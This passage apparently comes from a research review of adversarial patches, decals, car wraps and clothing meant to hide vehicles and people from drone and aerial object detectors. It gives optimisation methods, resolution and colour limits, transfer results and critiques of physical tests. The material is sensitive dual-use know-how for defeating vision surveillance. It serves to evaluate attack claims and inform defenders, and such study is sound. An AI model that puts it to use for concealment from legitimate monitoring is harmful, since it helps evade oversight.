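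These attacks are limited more by how much the attacker knows about the model. Hanfeld's and Nemcovsky's teams attacked networks they knew completely, and FlyTrap's best results also came against trackers whose workings were known. Xie and colleagues did not reverse-engineer a commercial tracker themselves, so against the consumer drones they had to use umbrellas designed for other trackers, and most of these failed.

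Other sensors could also expose the error. A sensor that measures distance directly could show that the person is 4 metres away when the box implies 12. The drone that Xie and colleagues built carried a depth camera, which can make this measurement, but its controller used only the position and area of the box. They describe this as the most widely used way to control distance today. Similarly, satellite positioning and motion sensors could reveal an error in visual odometry. An extra sensor helps only if the controller uses its readings when they disagree with the camera.

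## How much of a printed pattern survives distance, angle and ink

The two sides first disagree about whether enough of a printed pattern reaches the recognition model when the camera is tens of metres up. Distance makes the pattern smaller in the image, a slanted view squashes it, and the printer changes its colours. In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues studied these losses in a simulated city, then printed a pattern and photographed it on model vehicles.

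### The resolution limit

Their pattern is a decal two metres square, which the program stores as a grid of 256 by 256 coloured elements. If R is the number of elements along one side, s is the length of that side in metres and g is the ground sample distance in metres, then along each side of an image pixel there are

elements per pixel = R × g / s

The simulated camera has a ground sample distance of 0.056 metres from about 40 metres up, so each pixel spans 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17 elements of the decal in each direction and averages the colours of about 51 elements. The whole decal is about 36 pixels across. The camera needs at least one pixel per stripe to record alternating light and dark stripes, so stripes narrower than 5.6 centimetres blur into a single colour.

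A finer pattern doesn't help. Doubling R doubles the number of elements per pixel, but the decal still spans s/g, or 36 pixels. Spanning more pixels requires a larger sheet, a lower drone or a longer lens. The attacker can choose only the sheet, which has to fit on the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blurred the pattern to match this limit during optimisation, so that its effect could not depend on detail the camera would lose.

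Real cameras lose more than this calculation suggests. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, point out that earlier designers usually imitated distance by shrinking the digital pattern. The further away the real print was, the less it looked like the shrunken version. One reason is that cameras often have a filter that deliberately blurs the light before it reaches the sensor, to prevent false stripes. The camera's software then sharpens the picture and adjusts its colours. The air also shifts every colour towards that of the sky:

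colour at distance d = original colour × e^(−βd) + sky colour × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here β is larger in hazier air. The difference between any two colours in the pattern shrinks by the factor e^(−βd), so haze can weaken even the parts that the camera resolves.

Cheng and colleagues photographed printed images at several distances, used the photographs to fit a model of these effects, and included that model when optimising their patterns. Only the broad shapes in a pattern survive from far away, and the shapes that worked best at long range differed from those that worked best close up. They therefore optimised the broad shapes mainly for long range and the fine texture mainly for short range. They report that the resulting patterns hid people at varying distances. They worked at ground level and at distances up to about 40 metres, beyond which the detectors could not reliably find people anyway.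 Their work suggests that designing for distance can overcome some of the loss.

Ordinary patches lose their effect much sooner. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 study, photographed 30 types of patch with a phone and found that the detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance increased to 9 metres. This fits the earlier digital test in which Hartnett and colleagues eliminated a patch's effect by shrinking it by about a tenth.

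Coarser patterns hold up better. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes a program that groups a pattern's pixels into blocks of a single colour and adjusts the blocks during optimisation. On stored photographs of people, the best of these patterns cut a known detector's average precision from 100 to 16 per cent. An earlier pattern without blocks cut it to 25 per cent, and random colours cut it to 92 per cent. Grouping the pixels after optimisation didn't help.

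The researchers then showed the patterns on a screen attached to life-sized cardboard cut-outs. The coarse patterns usually beat the earlier pattern at 2 to 9 metres and kept some effect at steep angles. But all the patterns tended to weaken with distance, and the results were erratic.

A pattern can also be too coarse. In the digital tests, patterns with fewer than about 1,000 blocks had little effect. If the same were true of vehicles seen from above, Shrestha and colleagues' decal would have too few pixels to show that many blocks once the drone climbed past about 45 metres. The threshold comes from a different task and detector, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why larger blocks can offset distance only up to a point.

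### Height and angle in the simulated city

Shrestha and colleagues computed their decal from 855 views of seven vehicles and tested it on 2,534 views of three others, a box truck and two pickups. They mainly attacked segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image instead of drawing boxes around objects. They counted a vehicle as found if the overlap between the area the model labelled and the vehicle's true area was at least half of the total area the two covered. An attack succeeded if the model found the vehicle without the decal but not with it.

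The table shows results against SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model whose internals the attacker knew, with the camera pointing almost straight down. The decal's width in pixels follows from the camera's focal length.

| Height | Width of decal in the image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47–75 pixels | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 36–47 pixels | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 28–36 pixels | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 23–28 pixels | 3.6% |

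An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the fall comes from the optimised pattern becoming less effective. Shrestha and colleagues say this is consistent with the resolution limit, but that limit probably doesn't explain the steepest part of the fall, where success dropped by almost three quarters between the two lowest height bands. The program had already removed detail that a camera at 40 metres could not record, so a camera below that height should have captured nearly everything that remained. The model may respond differently when the vehicle and decal appear smaller, even if the decal's pattern is still clear.

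The success rate also fell as the view became more slanted, from 28.9 per cent within 10 degrees of straight down to 17.2 per cent between 20 and 30 degrees, 4.0 per cent between 40 and 50 degrees, and zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day mattered less. The rate was 17.4 per cent in the morning, 11.8 per cent at midday and 10.8 per cent in the evening.

Distance also affects the figures for angle, because the simulated drone stayed within the same range of heights as the angle increased and so had to move further from the vehicle. From 40 metres up and 60 degrees off vertical, it was 80 metres away. At that distance the decal is about 18 pixels wide, and the slant halves its depth to 9 pixels, so it covers an eighth as many pixels as it does from directly overhead at the same height.

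Shrestha and colleagues had also computed the decal only from views within 8 degrees of vertical, so the drop to zero shows only that a decal designed for an overhead camera fails from the side. A decal designed for slanted views might still work, though it would occupy few pixels in the image. If the whole car were wrapped in a pattern, some of the pattern would always face the camera.

### The printer's colours

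Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours, then scanned it to measure which colours their printer could reproduce. On a standard scale where a difference of 1 is barely visible, half of the printed colours differed from the requested colour by more than 14.4. The printed colours were also 46 per cent less vivid on average.

They then computed two decals with identical settings except for the available colours. One could use evenly spaced colours from the whole digital range, and the other only colours that the printer had produced. They repeated each optimisation three times from different random starting points. The table gives average success rates for some of the models, and the rate for an unoptimised decal of the same size.

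| Model | Type | Evenly spaced colours | Printer's colours | Unoptimised decal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Segmentation | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIPSeg, prompted with "a car" | Segmentation | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 5.4% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| FCOS | Detector | 6.6% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

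Restricting the colours clearly strengthened the attack on three of the six ordinary segmentation models. It clearly weakened the attack on two of the four detectors and on CLIPSeg, which segments whatever a text prompt describes. The differences for the remaining models were too small or too variable to interpret.

It is surprising that a smaller choice of colours could help an attacker. Shrestha and colleagues tested eleven more decals against SegFormer-B0 and found no support for one possible explanation, that duller or fewer colours steer the optimiser towards simple shapes that survive in the image. Making the colours as vivid as the evenly spaced set did not weaken the attack, and varying their number from 3 to 32 had no consistent effect.

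The particular hues mattered much more. Three sets of random hues, similar to the printer's colours in number, brightness and vividness, gave success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 per cent. The researchers ran each optimisation only once and don't know why some hues work better than others. Their results show that limiting a pattern to printable colours doesn't necessarily make it weaker. They compared the two original decals only in simulation, so they didn't measure how much less effective a decal with unprintable colours would be once printed.

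### How much any object on the roof would do

The last column of the table gives the success rate of a size-matched control decal. Shrestha and colleagues subtract this from the optimised decal's success rate to get the net success, which they attribute to the optimised pattern. For FCOS and the printer's colours, the first run gave 5.3 − 4.9 = 0.4 percentage points. Net success did not exceed 2.6 points against any detector with either set of colours, even though the attacker knew RetinaNet's internals. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against the detectors came from putting any decal of that size on the vehicle.

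Segmentation models did worse. In the first run with the printer's colours, the net success was 59.6 points against DeepLabv3 and 12.7 points against SegFormer-B0. But the success rate counts only the views in which the model found the vehicle to begin with, which were 678 of 2,534 for DeepLabv3 and 1,800 for SegFormer-B0. As a share of all views, the optimised pattern made the difference in about 16 per cent for DeepLabv3 and about 9 per cent for SegFormer-B0, a much smaller gap.

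The measured benefit of a pattern also depends on the control. In the first run, the optimised decal fooled SegFormer-B0 in 12.7 per cent of cases. The unoptimised decal, which looked like an ordinary cargo marking, fooled it in 0.1 per cent, and a plain grey square of the same size fooled it in 8.2 per cent, only 4.5 points less than the optimised decal. The grey square is the better control for answering sceptics who ask whether a pattern does better than a tarpaulin.

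These results are weaker evidence against garish patterns. Shrestha and colleagues required their decal to keep the general layout of the cargo marking and to meet the limits on detail and colour. This left the optimiser with 1,386 adjustable values, compared with 196,608 for an unrestricted decal. The unrestricted decal fooled SegFormer-B0 in 26.5 per cent of cases, about twice as often as the restricted one. The detectors' strong resistance may be partly due to the same restrictions, which would not apply to an attacker willing to put a conspicuous sheet on the roof.

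### One pattern for every scene

Most of the damage occurred directly under the decal, where even a plain object would hide part of the vehicle. To test whether their optimisation method was too weak or the task was too hard, Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate decal for each of 24 overhead views of the two pickups. They compared these with decals that had to work in every scene. "Pixels lost" are those that SegFormer-B0 stopped labelling as part of the vehicle.

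| Decal | Success rate | Vehicle pixels lost under the decal | Vehicle pixels lost outside the decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all scenes, printable | 41.7% | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| One for all scenes, unrestricted | 58.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| One per image, printable | 100% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| One per image, unrestricted | 100% | 48.4% | 47.0% |

The same method can therefore make the model miss nearly the whole vehicle when it has to work on only one image. In this test, having to work in all scenes weakened the decal much more than having to be printable. The first requirement cut the loss outside an unrestricted decal from 47.0 to 6.5 per cent, while making the single-image decals printable cut that loss by less than half.

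Shrestha and colleagues' unrestricted decal removed only 3.3 per cent of vehicle pixels outside its own area, even on the images they had used to compute it. The figure fell to 2.2 per cent on new vehicles, so most of the difficulty arose in the optimisation rather than from unfamiliar vehicles.

A decal made for a single image shows only an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, because the attacker can't have the image in advance. The comparison still helps in judging other studies. Shrestha and colleagues point out that a picture of a patch disrupting a model far beyond its edges means little unless the reader knows how many other scenes the patch had to work in.

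### On the roof or around the car

Placement also affects how much of a pattern's digital success carries over to print. Woo and Lee compared a roof patch, strips around three sides of a car, and strips along two sides. They inserted the patterns into stored images from the side street that Du and colleagues had used, and targeted a YOLOv3 detector of which they had full knowledge. Without a pattern, the detector's mAP was 56.22 per cent.

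| Placement | Objectness reduction, optimised | Objectness reduction, random colours | mAP, optimised | mAP, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around three sides | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46% | 27.28% |
| Along two sides | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85% | 39.65% |
| On the roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98% | 20.01% |

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips on the ground around the car reduced objectness most, but the roof patch left the detector with the lowest mAP. Woo and Lee conclude that the strips work best digitally, which holds on both measures if each patch is compared with random colours in the same place. Random colours on the roof impaired detection more than random colours on the ground, probably because they cover part of the car.

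In Du and colleagues' outdoor test, the order reversed and the printed roof patches worked best. Woo and Lee blame small placement errors, changes of viewpoint and partial covering of the strips. A roof patch moves with the car, so it stays aligned.

The strips were only 20 centimetres wide, so resolution is another possible explanation. From 40 metres, Shrestha and colleagues' simulated camera would record them as less than four pixels wide. But the strips worked well in the digital tests, which also scaled them to roughly their real size. Resolution could therefore be the cause only if a real camera blurs a narrow strip more than digital shrinking does, as Cheng and colleagues found at long range. Nobody has separated the effects of blur and poor alignment for these strips.

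Simulating bad weather during optimisation did not reliably help. Woo and Lee suspect that fog, rain and sudden changes in brightness push the optimiser towards conflicting changes and hide part of the pattern while it is being computed. Patterns computed without simulated weather kept much of their effect on test images with weather added. The strips around three sides still cut objectness by 78.02 per cent, and the roof patch cut it by 64.09 per cent.

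### Twenty-one failures on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decal at a small scale and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. A model can stand in for a real vehicle if the camera is proportionally closer. For example, a model 50 times shorter than the vehicle covers the same number of pixels at a distance 50 times smaller. They took 24 pairs of photographs under three kinds of lighting, with each pair taken from the same position with and without the decal. In 21 pairs, the camera's height, scaled up to match a real vehicle, was within the range they had simulated.

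RetinaNet found the vehicle without the decal in all 21 pairs, and the decal never hid it. To see how high the true success rate could still be, suppose that it is p and that the attempts are independent. The chance of 21 failures in a row is then (1 − p)^21. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper bound:

(1 − p)^21 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The test therefore rules out success rates above 13.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but the printed decal could still have worked as well as the simulated one. Shrestha and colleagues use a simulated rate of 12.1 per cent for comparison, and at that rate 21 failures in a row would happen about 7 per cent of the time. Across all the simulated views, the decal fooled RetinaNet in only 5.1 per cent of cases, and at that rate 21 failures in a row would happen about a third of the time.

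The true bound is probably higher, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If the photographs from each position always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to seven attempts, and the bound would rise to 35 per cent. The decal did succeed once at very close range. The researchers reasonably left that pair out because its equivalent height was below the simulated range. The success fits the simulations, in which the effect was stronger at lower heights.

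The test also left out the most promising target, SegFormer-B0. Shrestha and colleagues had intended to include it, but it recognised the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs without a decal, so the simulated success rate of 69.1 per cent at low height has not been tested with printed decals. Scaling preserves the number of pixels but does not reproduce haze, a moving drone, or the way light reflects from a full-sized vehicle outdoors. The researchers warn against treating their result as a limit on attacks on real vehicles.

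### A test at full scale

Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 12.1 per cent success rate from zero would take around 100 pairs of photographs at a fixed height and angle. If all 100 attempts failed and were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3 per cent. They suggest using a fixed camera rig and, ideally, a full-sized vehicle outdoors.

Showing that the pattern does better than a plain sheet would take many more photographs. If the real rates matched those for SegFormer-B0, 12.7 per cent for the optimised decal and 8.2 per cent for a grey square, the test would need about 720 independent photographs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the standard sample-size formula. Frames of one parked car are not independent, so the test would need many vehicles and several sites.

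A cheaper first test would be to fly at 20 to 30 metres with the camera pointing straight down, the conditions in which the simulated decal worked best. If its 69.1 per cent success rate carried over to real vehicles, five independent trials would all fail only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A few flights could therefore cast serious doubt on the simulated result or give good reason to continue.

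The drone could then climb in steps, repeating the comparison between a bare roof, a grey sheet, an unoptimised decal and an optimised one at each height. The designers should compute a separate pattern for each height and viewing angle, so that a failure could not be blamed on a pattern made for a different view. They should also test each pattern on a model they know and on one that other people trained on different images. The optimised pattern would stop being useful at the height where it no longer beats the grey sheet. If that happened at 40 metres, the patterns could still matter for low-flying drones, but an attacker hiding from a higher aircraft would do just as well with a plain sheet.

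## Whether one camouflage works from every side and against unknown models

A pattern wrapped around the whole car is the obvious choice against a drone that circles its target, because some of it always faces the camera. It has to work from every direction, however, and usually against a detector its designer has never examined. Recent wraps do both well in simulation, but the effect was much smaller when a Chinese team wrapped a real Peugeot in 2026.

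### Wrapping a pattern around a car

To compute a full wrap, designers start with a three-dimensional computer model of the car, built from many small flat surfaces. The pattern itself is a flat image called a texture. It works like a sewing pattern, with one area for the bonnet, another for the left front door and so on. For any camera position, a program called a renderer works out which point of the texture each pixel should show. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, write the finished picture as

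image = S × car(T, φ) + (1 − S) × background

T is the texture and φ is the camera's angle and distance. S is 1 where the car is and 0 everywhere else, so the formula pastes the rendered car into a background, usually from the driving simulator CARLA. As with a flat patch, the designer then looks for the texture with the lowest average loss over all the views.

This requires a differentiable renderer, which can also calculate how changing the texture would affect each pixel. Suppose a pixel on the door takes 70 per cent of its colour from one texture point and 30 per cent from a neighbouring point. If the detector's loss has a slope of 0.2 at that pixel, the pixel contributes 0.14 to the slope at the first point and 0.06 to the slope at the second. The program adds up these contributions over every pixel and view, then adjusts the texture.

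The engine that CARLA runs on cannot supply these slopes, so designers have worked around it. CAMOU (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the simulator. FCA (2021) used a separate differentiable renderer to apply a texture over the whole car body, then transferred the car into simulated scenes, where it looked pasted in, without the right shadows. DTA (2022) added a network that reproduced shadows, ACTIVE (2023) improved how the pattern fits curved surfaces, and RAUCA (2024) added weather.

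According to *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), FCA and RAUCA produce a texture fitted to one car model, whereas DTA and ACTIVE produce a square pattern that the installer enlarges and repeats over the whole vehicle. The repeated square fits any car without the cutting and stretching that a fitted texture needs to go on a different model.

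### When views and distances conflict

A change that helps to hide the car from the left may make it easier to find from the front. Liang and colleagues argue that averaging such changes wastes much of the effort, because opposing changes cancel out. They instead rank the views by loss, so that the view in which the detector finds the car most easily comes first. From each later view's change, they remove whatever overlaps with the changes already accepted:

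g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁

Suppose the best change to two colour values is g₁ = (3, 0) for the worst view and g₂ = (−2, 1) for another. Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which helps the worst view only slightly. The formula reduces g₂ to (0, 1), so the average becomes (1.5, 0.5). This helps the worst view more but harms the other. If the other view then becomes the worst, it takes priority on the next pass.

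A distant car covers few pixels, so the renderer samples only scattered points of the texture, and only those points change during optimisation. Close views change nearly the whole texture. Liang and colleagues copy each sampled point's gradient to nearby points that the renderer skipped, which makes the changes from distant views as continuous as those from close views. In their tests, this helped more than ranking the views. YOLOv3's average precision was 11.75 per cent without either method, 8.63 with ranking, 3.45 with gradient copying, and 2.16 with both.

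They tested several wraps on a simulated Audi, photographing it from all around at eight camera heights. The table shows the average precision, in per cent, of YOLOv3, the detector they had also used to compute their wrap. The columns give the nadir angle, where 90 degrees is level with the car and 30 degrees is the nearest to overhead that they tried.

| Wrap | 90° | 60° | 45° | 30° | Average of all eight |
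|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.57 | 96.24 | 85.42 | 45.30 | 90.17 |
| FCA | 93.37 | 39.78 | 10.50 | 3.31 | 52.56 |
| DTA | 76.80 | 56.91 | 22.10 | 0.55 | 54.49 |
| ACTIVE | 65.19 | 19.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 32.18 |
| RAUCA | 38.67 | 13.81 | 1.66 | 0.00 | 13.19 |
| Liang and colleagues | 12.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.16 |

All the wraps worked best from high up. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which can't be covered but are barely visible from above. But the detector's average precision on the bare car was also less than half as high from above as at ground level. It had been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, few of which show cars from overhead. The zeros in the 30-degree column are therefore weak evidence of how well the wraps would work against a detector trained for drones.

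Camouflage that works well on average over all sides can also have a weak spot. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-PGA* that three earlier wraps failed at similar combinations of angle and height, apparently because of the car's shape and its uncovered parts. A drone that flies a full circle around the car is likely to pass through those positions, and one clear sighting may be enough for its operator.

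Camouflage can also weaken when the camera moves. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) tested CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA in a simulator with cameras that orbited or flew over the car, in nine kinds of weather and lighting. All three lost some of their effect. The paper also criticises the common shortcut of pasting the pattern over a placeholder after the scene has been rendered. An error of a couple of pixels can make the pattern look very different from one frame to the next, and the paper argues that this leads studies to overestimate how well attacks work.

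### Light that the designer can change

Lou and colleagues replaced the simulated car with a Gaussian splat, a scene made of a great many soft-edged coloured blobs whose positions and colours a program fits to photographs. A splat can look almost like a photograph and is differentiable. But in an ordinary splat, each blob can change colour with the viewing direction to reproduce reflections. An optimiser can therefore give the car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which no printed film could do.

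R-PGA separates the colour of the surface from the light falling on it. Each blob has a single base colour, a roughness value and a value for metallic shine. The program uses these to calculate how the blob would look under a chosen sky. The optimiser can change only the base colour. A second model repaints the background to match the new light.

The method also concentrates on difficult conditions. The program keeps a difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and after each attempt it averages that score with the latest loss. It then picks combinations with a probability proportional to e raised to the score, so one with a score of 2 comes up about 2.7 times as often as one with a score of 1. This step lowered the average precision of six detectors from 9.68 to 6.77 per cent, compared with 61.26 per cent for the bare car.

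Lou and colleagues then put printed patterns on a 1:24 model Audi and took about 1,200 photographs of each under three levels of light. Their pattern cut YOLOv3's average precision from 91.31 per cent for the bare car to 28.40. They describe a version of RAUCA as the strongest rival, at 34.52, and report a lead of 6.1 points. But their results show that ACTIVE did better than RAUCA, at 32.83, so the lead was 4.4 points.

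The same test provides an outside check on Liang and colleagues' wrap, which left YOLOv3 with 2.16 per cent in their own simulation. In Lou and colleagues' simulation, which included views from directly overhead, it left 12.07 per cent. On the model car it left 56.17 per cent on average and 81.51 per cent in low light. The wrap may have been at a disadvantage because it was designed for an Audi E-Tron and the model car was an Audi Q5. Even so, it lost most of its effect when it was printed and tested on a different car in low light.

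The photographs were also taken at close range. At a scale of 1:24, the camera distances of 20 to 50 centimetres correspond to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. Neither team's simulations went beyond 20 metres. These distances are typical for a car's camera, but a surveillance drone would usually be much higher.

### People who move

Camouflage is harder to design for clothing than for car paint because bodies bend and fabric folds. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) rendered clothed people in many poses and at four sizes, and estimated the lighting from each background. Their loss measures how much the detector's best "person" box overlaps with the real person. They wanted to disrupt the box because a well-placed one reveals where a person is even if its confidence is low.

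Varying the size of the person increased how often the clothing hid people from Faster R-CNN in simulation, from 58.96 to 93.02 per cent of cases. These are miss rates, so they include people the detector would have missed even in ordinary clothes.

Yan and colleagues present the clothing as protection against drones, but they computed its pattern only for cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal. At those angles, a drone 20 metres away across the ground would be at most 6.5 metres above the wearer. They printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed one person from a drone in different poses and from different angles and distances. They report that the pattern remained effective against five detectors. However, they do not describe filming the same person from a drone in ordinary clothes, so the test does not show how much of the effect came from the pattern.

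*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) has a better test design, for clothing meant to fool both ordinary and thermal cameras. Five volunteers took turns wearing the optimised clothes, clothes with a random pattern, and ordinary clothes, with cameras all around them at 2 to 15 metres. The researchers report that the optimised clothes worked across scenes, angles and distances. Nobody seems to have run a similar test from a drone.

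### Detectors the designer has never seen

An attacker rarely knows which detector a drone carries, so the wrap has to transfer to other models. Liang's and Lou's teams designed their wraps for YOLOv3 and tested them on other detectors in simulation. The table gives average precision in per cent, first for the bare car, then for the wrapped one. The teams used different views, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

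| Detector | Liang and colleagues | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used in the design) | 90.2 → 2.2 | 52.5 → 2.3 |
| YOLOX | 95.3 → 22.7 | 74.0 → 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 → 14.6 | 57.1 → 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 → 28.1 | 62.7 → 5.7 |
| DETR (a variant in Lou's test) | 97.6 → 6.3 | 58.8 → 2.1 |
| PVT | 90.4 → 28.3 | 73.1 → 25.2 |
| DINO | – | 89.9 → 74.2 |
| GLIP | – | 93.9 → 67.5 |

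The first six detectors have quite different designs, and the wraps sharply reduced the performance of all of them. But all six were trained on COCO, so they may depend on similar features. DINO and GLIP, which are larger, general-purpose vision models, kept 83 and 72 per cent of their average precision against the same R-PGA wrap that left most of the first six nearly unable to detect the cars. Lou and colleagues call this strong transfer because rival wraps did worse, yet a drone operator who switched to one of these models would still find most of the cars. The team tested the printed version only against YOLOv3, so it is unknown whether that version works against other detectors.

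In Yan and colleagues' clothing study, how well a pattern worked against other detectors depended heavily on the detector it was designed for. A pattern made for Faster R-CNN hid people from YOLOv9 in 56.34 per cent of simulated cases, but one made for YOLOv8 did so in only 13.64 per cent. Against YOLOv8, the Faster R-CNN pattern had a success rate of 66.10 per cent, close to the 66.86 per cent for the pattern made for YOLOv8. An attacker can therefore do without the target model by designing for a suitable substitute, but has no obvious way to tell in advance which substitute will work. *AdvTiles* (2026), another clothing study, reports an average success rate of 86.2 per cent across several detectors, but such an average can hide large differences between them.

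*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) helps show how much of the transfer between models comes from optimisation. Its patterns resemble military splinter camouflage, with angular patches in a fixed set of colours that the optimiser can move but not recolour. The researchers designed the patterns for one version of YOLOv10, digitally dressed people in them, and compared them with random arrangements in the same colours. Across YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, the optimised patterns lowered average precision by 0.37 more than the random ones on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.18 for the most resistant model to 0.51 for the least. The arrangement of the patches therefore matters, but it depends on the colours, since recolouring a finished pattern from another set removed most of its effect. These tests were all digital, and the detectors all belonged to the YOLO family.

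### Patterns that look natural from above

The strongest wraps tend to be garish, so a person checking the video would notice them. Yan and colleagues tried to avoid this by penalising colours far from standard military shades. In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to judge how natural a pattern looks, using preferences from AI models.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs while keeping their shading and shape, instead of using a three-dimensional model of a car. One version copies the ground right around the car. The other copies something common in that type of scene, such as trees for a car park, so that the vehicle would not need repainting whenever it moved. They trained the generator first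 to imitate these surroundings, and then to lower a detector's confidence as well.

The tests used aerial photographs of New Zealand with a ground sample distance of 12.5 centimetres, at which a car is roughly 36 by 14 pixels. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 98.3 per cent to 18.3 with the local version and 27.5 with the scene version. Camouflage designed for Faster R-CNN also lowered YOLOv8's score from 95.4 to 19.3 per cent, and YOLOv5's from 97.4 to 32.3, averaged over the two versions. All three detectors performed well on the unaltered photographs, so the results avoid the main weakness of the tests on COCO detectors.

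But the generator paints a new camouflage for every photograph. Shrestha and colleagues' decals showed how much easier that is than making one pattern for every scene. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model three-dimensional shape or changes of viewpoint. In a physical test, they projected the edited images onto 3D-printed models, and the detector's confidence clearly dropped. This shows that the colours can survive being photographed again, but not that a painted car would stay hidden as a drone moved around it.

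Some of the effect may also be ordinary camouflage. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, correctly recognised whether a vehicle was present in 96.3 per cent of the original aerial images but only about 11 per cent of the edited ones. A car that is only 36 pixels long and painted to look like grass could fool almost any observer. In the human study, participants chose this method over two others as the best match for the surroundings in 53.1 per cent of cases for the local version and 85.3 per cent for the scene version. The study did not measure whether participants could find the car, which would matter more to someone hiding from an analyst.

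Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, did compute one texture for many cars and scenes, and attacked detectors trained for overhead images. They measured success as the number of newly missed vehicles minus the number newly found, divided by the number found originally. They then tested the textures in more realistic simulated images than those used for the design:

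| Texture | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 70.02% |
| Windows left clear | 44.43% |
| Windows clear, coarse blocks, five fixed colours | 44.64% |
| Random coarse blocks in fixed colours, windows covered | 20.24% |

Leaving the windows clear, as a real driver must, reduced the effect by more than a third. The most practical texture still did more than twice as well as the random one, even though the random one covered the windows too. This is the best evidence that a single wrap can work from above for reasons beyond its loud colours. However, the attacked detectors were trained on synthetic images and scored only 50 to 63 per cent on real photographs, while versions trained on real photographs scored over 80. The researchers did not attack the better versions or print any of the textures.

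### The wrapped Peugeot

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered a Peugeot 307 in printed matt film, leaving its windows, wheels and lights bare. They photographed it outdoors before and after, facing north, south, east and west. They took the pictures while walking around it at two distances and from a roof about two storeys up. They ran the resulting 394 photographs through six detectors trained on COCO. They had already tested the camouflage in simulation and on scale models. The table shows the miss rate in per cent, first without the camouflage and then with it.

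| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78 → 59.50 | 31.56 → 19.84 | 3.87 → 17.00 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20 → 63.20 | 39.66 → 47.29 | 4.66 → 10.50 |
| YOLO11 | – | – | 4.39 → 7.35 |
| RT-DETR | 13.09 → 63.27 | 32.78 → 62.78 | 0.00 → 2.50 |
| SSD | – | – | 14.10 → 12.70 |
| Faster R-CNN | – | – | 13.60 → 10.40 |

YOLOv5 was the most affected, but it still detected the real wrapped car in 83 per cent of the photographs. RT-DETR missed it in one photograph in forty. SSD and Faster R-CNN detected the wrapped car slightly more often than the unwrapped one.

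Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. If the photographs were divided evenly, with about 197 of each car, RT-DETR's increase amounts to about five pictures. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, only the increases for YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. YOLOv8's is only just significant, and RT-DETR's narrowly misses. The test also overstates the significance, because pictures of one car are not independent. However, average precision fell for all six detectors, by 1.00 to 5.40 points.

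In simulation, the camouflage hid a net 43 per cent of the cars that YOLOv5 would otherwise have found, compared with 14 per cent in reality. But the simulated cars were harder to detect even without camouflage. YOLOv5 missed 29 per cent of the bare cars in simulation and only 4 per cent of the real ones. Cars that a detector barely recognises are easier to hide, so the gap is not due only to the effects of printing and daylight on the pattern. The scale models also do not fit a steady decline in the camouflage's effect from simulation to reality, since YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged model less often than the bare one. Its precision on the models fell from 97.40 to 45.13 per cent with the camouflage, so the pattern mostly caused wrong boxes there.

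The test probably understated how well the camouflage can work. The team had computed the texture for a different car, so they had to cut, stretch and blend it to fit the Peugeot. They also had to enlarge the pattern, which was made for 1:24 scale models. They had designed it to fool YOLOv3, which was not among the six detectors tested. The effect was strongest on YOLOv5 and weaker on each newer YOLO version, which is consistent with the camouflage transferring best to detectors closely related to YOLOv3.

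The team compared the wrap only with the bare car, which could have made it look more effective than it was. A random or plain wrap might have confused the detectors too. In Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' simulation, random blocks hid 20 per cent of the vehicles. The task was different, but that figure is larger than the wrap's whole effect on YOLOv5, so the optimised content may have contributed little.

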